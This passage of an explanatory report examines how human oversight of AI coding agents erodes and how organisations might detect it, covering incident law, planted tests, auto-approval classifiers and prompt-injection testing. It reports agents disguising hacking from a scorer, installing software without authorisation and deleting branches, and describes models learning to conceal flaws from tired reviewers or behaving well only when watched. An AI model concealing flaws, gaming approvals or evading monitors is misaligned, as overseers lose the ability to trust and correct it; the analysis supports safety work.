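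Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the part that contains Articles 12, 14 and 26. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

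The amendments did not postpone Article 73, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules that define those systems. It is therefore doubtful how much anyone has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models, not to companies that merely use agents. As enacted, it defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

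- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

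Developers must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A fall in reviewers' catch rate meets none of these definitions. Deception by a model can qualify before any harm occurs, but the legal definition covers only the model's conduct, regardless of whether anyone was paying attention. A developer whose staff approved every command without reading it would have nothing to report under this definition if its model had behaved well.

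The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be serious crimes if a person committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight". The risk must also involve the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so missing oversight alone does not meet the definition.

It is debatable whether the deception provision covers OpenAI's July incident. The agents tried to disguise their actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers rather than the automated scorer, and the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. The on-call staff's decision to let the June test continue would not by itself count as a critical safety incident.

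Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer could include its reviewers' results on planted tests in such a summary, but the law does not require this.

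## Where the security comparison holds and where it fails

Few laws require organisations to check whether human oversight has eroded, so the case for checking rests on whether security methods can detect and repair the erosion. That depends on five premises, which hold more easily for a stolen password than for a failing reviewer.

| Premise | A stolen password | A failing reviewer |
|---|---|---|
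| The problem leaves traces | A login from an unusual place | Changed modes, saved allow-rules, very fast approvals, missed planted tests |
| A sound baseline exists | The owner's usual logins | The reviewer's earlier results |
| Analysts can tell the problem from a legitimate change | They ask the owner who logged in | They ask whether anyone decided to give the agent more freedom |
| Someone independent of the failing part can respond | A security team whose own accounts are safe | An owner who doesn't share the reviewer's workload or deadline |
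| The response restores what was lost | A new password locks the thief out | Rest, help or a different control brings protection back |

### Traces and baselines

Turning on bypass mode or adding an allow-rule leaves a trace because someone has to change a setting, but a reviewer can stop paying attention without changing anything. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that are no longer under human control, draws on interviews to describe how people review agents less critically as the agents prove useful, gradually handing over decisions they never meant to delegate. An agent in that position has no need to hide, so detection has to focus on how the people around it behave.

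An organisation can create the missing evidence of inattention by planting tests for reviewers and recording the ones they miss. It can also check for fading skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and the results would show whether a developer could still write the deployment script they are approving. Both methods take working time, and neither detects the loss of informal oversight, such as when a manager stops asking what the agents did that week.

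Setting a baseline for oversight is harder. A company can treat an accountant's past logins as normal because nearly all of them were the accountant's, but a reviewer's past performance may never have been good. Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in seven, so an alert for departures from that baseline would not fire at a miss rate of 86%.

A fixed standard, like the minimum scores for airport screeners, can reveal that human approval was never adequate, which a search for decline would miss. Suppose a team answers 20,000 approval prompts a month and one in 1,000 is for a harmful command. If the team can tolerate missing one harmful command a month, its reviewers must catch 19 of the 20, or 95%. At the testers' rate, they would miss about 17. Organisations rarely know how many harmful commands arrive, but a rough guess is still useful. Even if only two arrived each month,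 reviewers would need to catch 50%, more than three times the testers' rate.

Zhu and Cai would also measure how well people intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they use and whether the system recovers. A reviewer who stops a faulty database conversion halfway has caught the error but may leave the database unusable.

### Erosion that someone authorised

Authorisation separates a thief's use of a password from ordinary use, but a developer who saves a broad allow-rule is usually authorised to do so. The log records what changed but not whether anyone weighed the risk, so the same usage figures can result from either fading vigilance or a sensible change of strategy.

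To avoid guessing at intentions, an organisation can extend its register of approved bypass sessions to include every approved increase in an agent's autonomy. Analysts can then compare the register with the record of actual increases and treat any increase without an entry as one that nobody decided on.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus offers a way to judge whether such an entry is justified. In its approach, organisations relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that more autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Reid and colleagues raise the similar possibility of assessing a general-purpose agent somewhat like an apprentice, by gathering evidence over time. They add that accountability would differ because nobody can punish an AI or hold it answerable.

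This test is weak when the evidence of reliability comes from the reviewers themselves. Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 actions and reviewers catch half of them, so they record 25. If their catch rate falls to 14%, they record seven. The agent seems to have improved by about 70% without changing, and it may gain more freedom just as reviewers are catching fewer of its mistakes. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a random sample of actions that a second person examines without time pressure.

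### Who responds, and what they restore

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends reducing an agent's autonomy when its behaviour looks abnormal. The system pauses the agent's actions or switches it to a dry run, withdraws its short-lived credentials and requires a person's approval. These steps make sense when the agent is failing, but when the reviewer is failing, requiring more approvals adds work for someone who already can't cope.

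The responder therefore has to be independent of the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer not to benefit from approving the agent's work. A developer with a deadline who approves their own agent's commands does not meet this condition. A large company can send the alert to a security engineer, but a start-up with two developers may have nobody to send it to and will have to rely more on automatic controls.

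A second AI model may not be independent either, because it may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case in which a reviewing agent's independence helped, but only partly. An agent installed a software package without authorisation after exposure to routine content that contained no attack. The next morning, a second agent, which ran on a different company's model and had not seen that content, reviewed the system and removed the package. Days later, a forensic review found 107 unauthorised directories and a corrupted registry of the first agent's skills, which the second agent had not cleaned up.

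An organisation could make the same mistake with a reviewer who has stopped reading prompts. Taking the reviewer off the queue leaves their past approvals in place. After a password theft, a security team investigates everything the thief did. The equivalent here is to re-examine everything the reviewer approved since they last did well on planted tests. If that covers 600 approvals and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the chance that at least one harmful command got through is up to 45%. The review should start with approvals that have lasting effects, such as new credentials, scheduled programs and wider permissions.

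The security comparison is weakest in assuming that oversight can be restored. A break can restore only the attention lost to tiredness, and Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. But an organisation can restore protection without improving the reviewer's performance, by pausing the agent, removing its access or giving the decision to a control that works better. The alert is still useful, provided the organisation treats it as a sign that a control has failed and doesn't simply tell the reviewer to concentrate.

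### What the comparison adds

Despite these gaps, security teams have useful habits that are often missing from agent oversight. One is deciding in advance who must act if something goes wrong. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026), every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log shows when an agent acted on a person's behalf. An analyst can then count agents' actions separately from people's and still know whom to call.

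Security teams also protect their records. *SoK* recommends logs that allow new entries but no edits. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The team keeps the log on a separate system because a developer who turns off permission prompts usually controls the laptop too, and the agent may be able to write to it.

Planted tests and rehearsals let an organisation find a weakness while nothing is at stake. If a reviewer approves a harmless deletion command planted as a test, the company loses no data and can examine the prompt, the queue and the time of day. If it waited for a real deletion, it would have fewer cases to learn from and people would have more reason to defend themselves. Anthropic reached a related conclusion from its usage data, that effective oversight will require new ways of monitoring agents after deployment.

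### Repair the reviewer or replace the control

An alert is useful only if the organisation knows what to change, and even people who agree about approval fatigue disagree about what that should be. Their differences are easier to see in the case of the developer whose agent, after a vague request to clean up, tried to delete a team's shared branches.

Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the work around the reviewer. The agent would finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole instead of prompting for each command. The developer might have to write down which branches they expected to lose before seeing the agent's list. At a high-stakes step, the interface might ask what assumption the approval rests on. The organisation would add breaks, rotate people between tasks and drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Many of these measures keep working when a reviewer's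 judgement fades. A scheduled break, for example, doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing that they are tired.

The proposal's weakness is that few trials have involved people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A developer who finds the questions tedious may look for a way to switch them off, which would create the bypass the design was meant to prevent.

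Anthropic would leave the routine decision to a classifier, which checks whether the user's request covered deleting shared branches. People would still review high-stakes changes to production systems. The catch rates Anthropic measured make this a strong position for routine commands.

However, automating approvals can move the burden elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, the proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. A team that spent 20 hours a week reviewing 40 pull requests would need 25 hours to review 50 with the same care. An organisation that monitored only permission prompts would conclude that its fatigue problem had disappeared, although the same people might now be skimming finished code.

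Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A person who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A change of mode soon after such a block would be a good trigger for an alert, because the person is overruling the strictest check.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, regards repeated human approval as a weak control. He told The Register that people start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." The Next Web describes his alternative as "accountability end to end", in which the person who deployed an agent remains responsible for what it does, even if they did not approve each step. Amazon also sets fixed rules against destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges, and narrows its permissions according to the task. A fixed rule could have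 stopped the branch deletion regardless of who was watching.

Accountability alone cannot stop an action, and Brandwine says none of Amazon's permission layers is foolproof. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to reach the same goal. He reports much better results when Amazon also explains to the agent why an action would harm production.

Amazon also still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an agent's bad advice, based on an outdated internal wiki, contributed to lost orders. The two policies are compatible because an expert who examines a few finished changes has a different job from a developer who answers a prompt every few minutes.

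Simon Willison, who prefers a classifier to constant approval prompts, worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He therefore wants to limit which data and tools an agent can reach. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete shared branches, it can't delete them even if a careless developer approves the action or an attack causes the classifier to wrongly allow it.

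Anthropic has evidence on prompt injection that Willison would like others to confirm. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode was 0.09%, so the models resisted almost every attack on their own, and the test provides little evidence about what the classifier adds. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

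Limiting an agent's access also makes erosion easier to detect. Protection then depends on a list of permissions, which a company can compare from month to month, rather than on a person's attention, which leaves few traces. But the limits make agents less useful to employees, who want them to have broad access. Permissions can also accumulate, just as allow-rules do.

**The Singapore Consensus** proposes that people make decisions at defined points, set according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and use monitoring, batch review and AI assistance for the rest. In the branch example, the agent could delete shared branches unattended only after it had a record of choosing the right ones. This approach is compatible with most of the other proposals, but each organisation must still decide how much evidence is enough.

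These proposals conflict less than they seem to if an organisation applies them in order. Access limits should come first where harm would be severe and irreversible, because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Automated approval suits the large volume of routine commands. People then have fewer decisions to make, which gives them time for the slower, more demanding reviews that Mitchell and colleagues propose.

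### When monitoring changes what reviewers do

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reviewers may try to avoid triggering alerts, as intruders do, but reviewers are colleagues who can learn the threshold from a policy document. If a company raises an alert for every approval made in under two seconds, reviewers can wait three seconds before approving. The recorded times then improve, but the share of problems reviewers catch stays the same. Similarly, if the company expects reviewers to ask for more evidence when stakes are high, they may send the requests without reading the answers.

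Part of the remedy is to use such measures only to choose where to look, and to judge oversight by planted tests, which come closer to measuring the result that matters. The tests need new material and some secrecy, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that data a company collects to support reviewers can end up in their performance evaluations. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to hide tiredness, and the company loses the honest complaints that would have been the easiest way to learn of overload.

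One compromise is to show reviewers their own figures and managers only the team's. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training people to notice when their attention is flagging, and private figures could help with that. The system could also offer a reviewer a break without informing a manager. But the owner of the alerts could no longer take one exhausted person off a critical queue, and a team average gives individuals little privacy in a team of three. An organisation with a few very dangerous queues might justify individual monitoring there and avoid it elsewhere.

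A related risk is that the last person to approve an action gets blamed, because a log that records a name for every approval makes that person easy to find. The Next Web reports that IBM has called putting humans in the loop "liability laundering", presumably because the reviewer takes on responsibility for a system that other people designed. Blaming the reviewer is unfair when prompts arrive faster than anyone could read them carefully.

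Turan describes oversight as partly a problem of allocating a limited budget of attention. On that view, when a reviewer misses planted commands, the company should first question whoever set the budget. It can test whether the reviewer is at fault by giving a rested, qualified colleague the same queue and the same kinds of planted command. If the colleague misses them too, the workload or the prompts are more likely to be the cause, and retraining the original reviewer would change little.

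Brandwine's rule avoids blaming the person at the prompt, but it can still blame the wrong person. A developer whose manager requires agents and sets an ambitious output target has deployed an agent without choosing the conditions. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles agreed in advance, such as the system's owner, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive person afterwards.

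The word "erosion" can mislead because it implies that oversight once worked. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and identifies four components of effective oversight, including adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do. An attentive reviewer may lack that knowledge from the first day, in which case an alert for decline would never go off.

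This applies especially to people who build software entirely by conversation with an agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that they may be unable to review the code at all. They therefore need secure default settings and automatic checks before they publish anything. A fixed standard would expose their inability to review the code, but breaks and shorter queues would not fix it.

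Reviewers' attention also comes too late if the agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible. Zhu and Cai call that notification rather than control. A company could test its reviewers every week, get excellent results and still have no control over that action.

### Careless approvals as training data

Erosion could also change the agents themselves. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop:

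1. A tired reviewer approves plans quickly because they sound fluent.
2. The developer's system counts those approvals as successes.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce what reviewers approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Those outputs encourage reviewers to check even less, and the next round of data is worse.

This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever work can be approved without being correct and properly examined, as the developer wants. The reviewer then becomes the part of the reward system that a model can exploit.

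An example with invented numbers shows when the incentive would reverse. An agent has a flawed plan and can either mention the flaw or leave it out. Alert reviewers approve 40% of plans that mention it and 30% of plans that leave it out, because they often notice the omission. Tired reviewers approve 70% and 95%, because a plan without warnings is easier to accept. If t is the share of decisions that tired reviewers make, the approval rates in per cent are:

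Flaw mentioned: 40 + 30t

Flaw left out: 30 + 65t

Not mentioning the flaw earns more approvals once t exceeds 10/35, or about 29%. Training on approvals could therefore favour concealing flaws even when most reviewers are alert.

Some commercial products already have some of the ingredients. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the maker of the coding tool Cursor trains its suggestion model on which suggestions users accept and reject. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor also uses people's reactions to train its coding agent, Composer. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor warns that models readily find ways to cheat such rewards.

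Neither account demonstrates the whole loop. Accepting a suggested line of code differs from approving a dangerous command, and whether an edit survives is a better measure than whether someone clicked yes. But an edit with a hidden flaw also survives until someone notices the flaw, so this measure still depends partly on how carefully people check.

Detecting erosion could help break the loop. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on preferences only if developers audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. A developer could discard approvals from periods when reviewers did badly on planted tests. Reid and colleagues warn against training an agent on safety monitors' scores, because that would reward the agent for evading the monitors. Reviewers' scores on planted tests measure people rather than the agent, so they carry less of that risk if developers use them only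 to filter the training data. An agent that learned to make its reviewers less vigilant could still distort those scores.

### What logs cannot show about a model's aims

Monitoring for eroded oversight can do much to prevent an agent from causing harm where people use it (deployment safety), because it helps an organisation notice that a safeguard has stopped working and limit what the agent can do until it is fixed. It provides much less evidence about whether the model's aims are the ones its developers intended (alignment).

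Imagine two agents that clean up branches for a year and leave identical logs. One aims to do what the developers want. The other aims to win approval, and would delete evidence of its mistakes if it expected nobody to look. Bayes' rule shows what a log can contribute:

odds of misalignment after seeing the log = odds before × P(log if misaligned) ÷ P(log if aligned)

Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave visibly in one session in 1,000 and an aligned one never would. After 1,000 clean sessions, a 10% estimated probability of misalignment should fall to about 4%. But if the misaligned model behaves well whenever anyone records it, clean sessions are equally likely from either model, and the estimate stays at 10% even after a million of them.

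Planted commands don't change this, because they test the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues also describe tests for the agent, such as asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. These tests can expose an agent that hides failures, but an agent that detected the test could pass it and behave differently elsewhere.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider agents that learn which failures people are unlikely to catch. Such an agent could choose its explanations or timing so that reviewers miss a harmful action. A security team could check whether an agent's riskiest requests cluster late in the day, when reviewers are tired. A cluster would not prove intent, since people may leave deployments until the end of the day. The check would also miss an agent that spread out its requests.

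Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening. The Singapore Consensus states that its advice on managing agents covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work exactly as engineered yet effectively pursue misaligned goals.

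Some people conclude instead that better alignment will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while organisations are deploying agents now. They also argue that training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if those people have stopped checking what they approve. Attentive reviewers can't establish a model's goals, but they can keep careless approvals out of its training and prevent some of the harm it might do while researchers study those goals.
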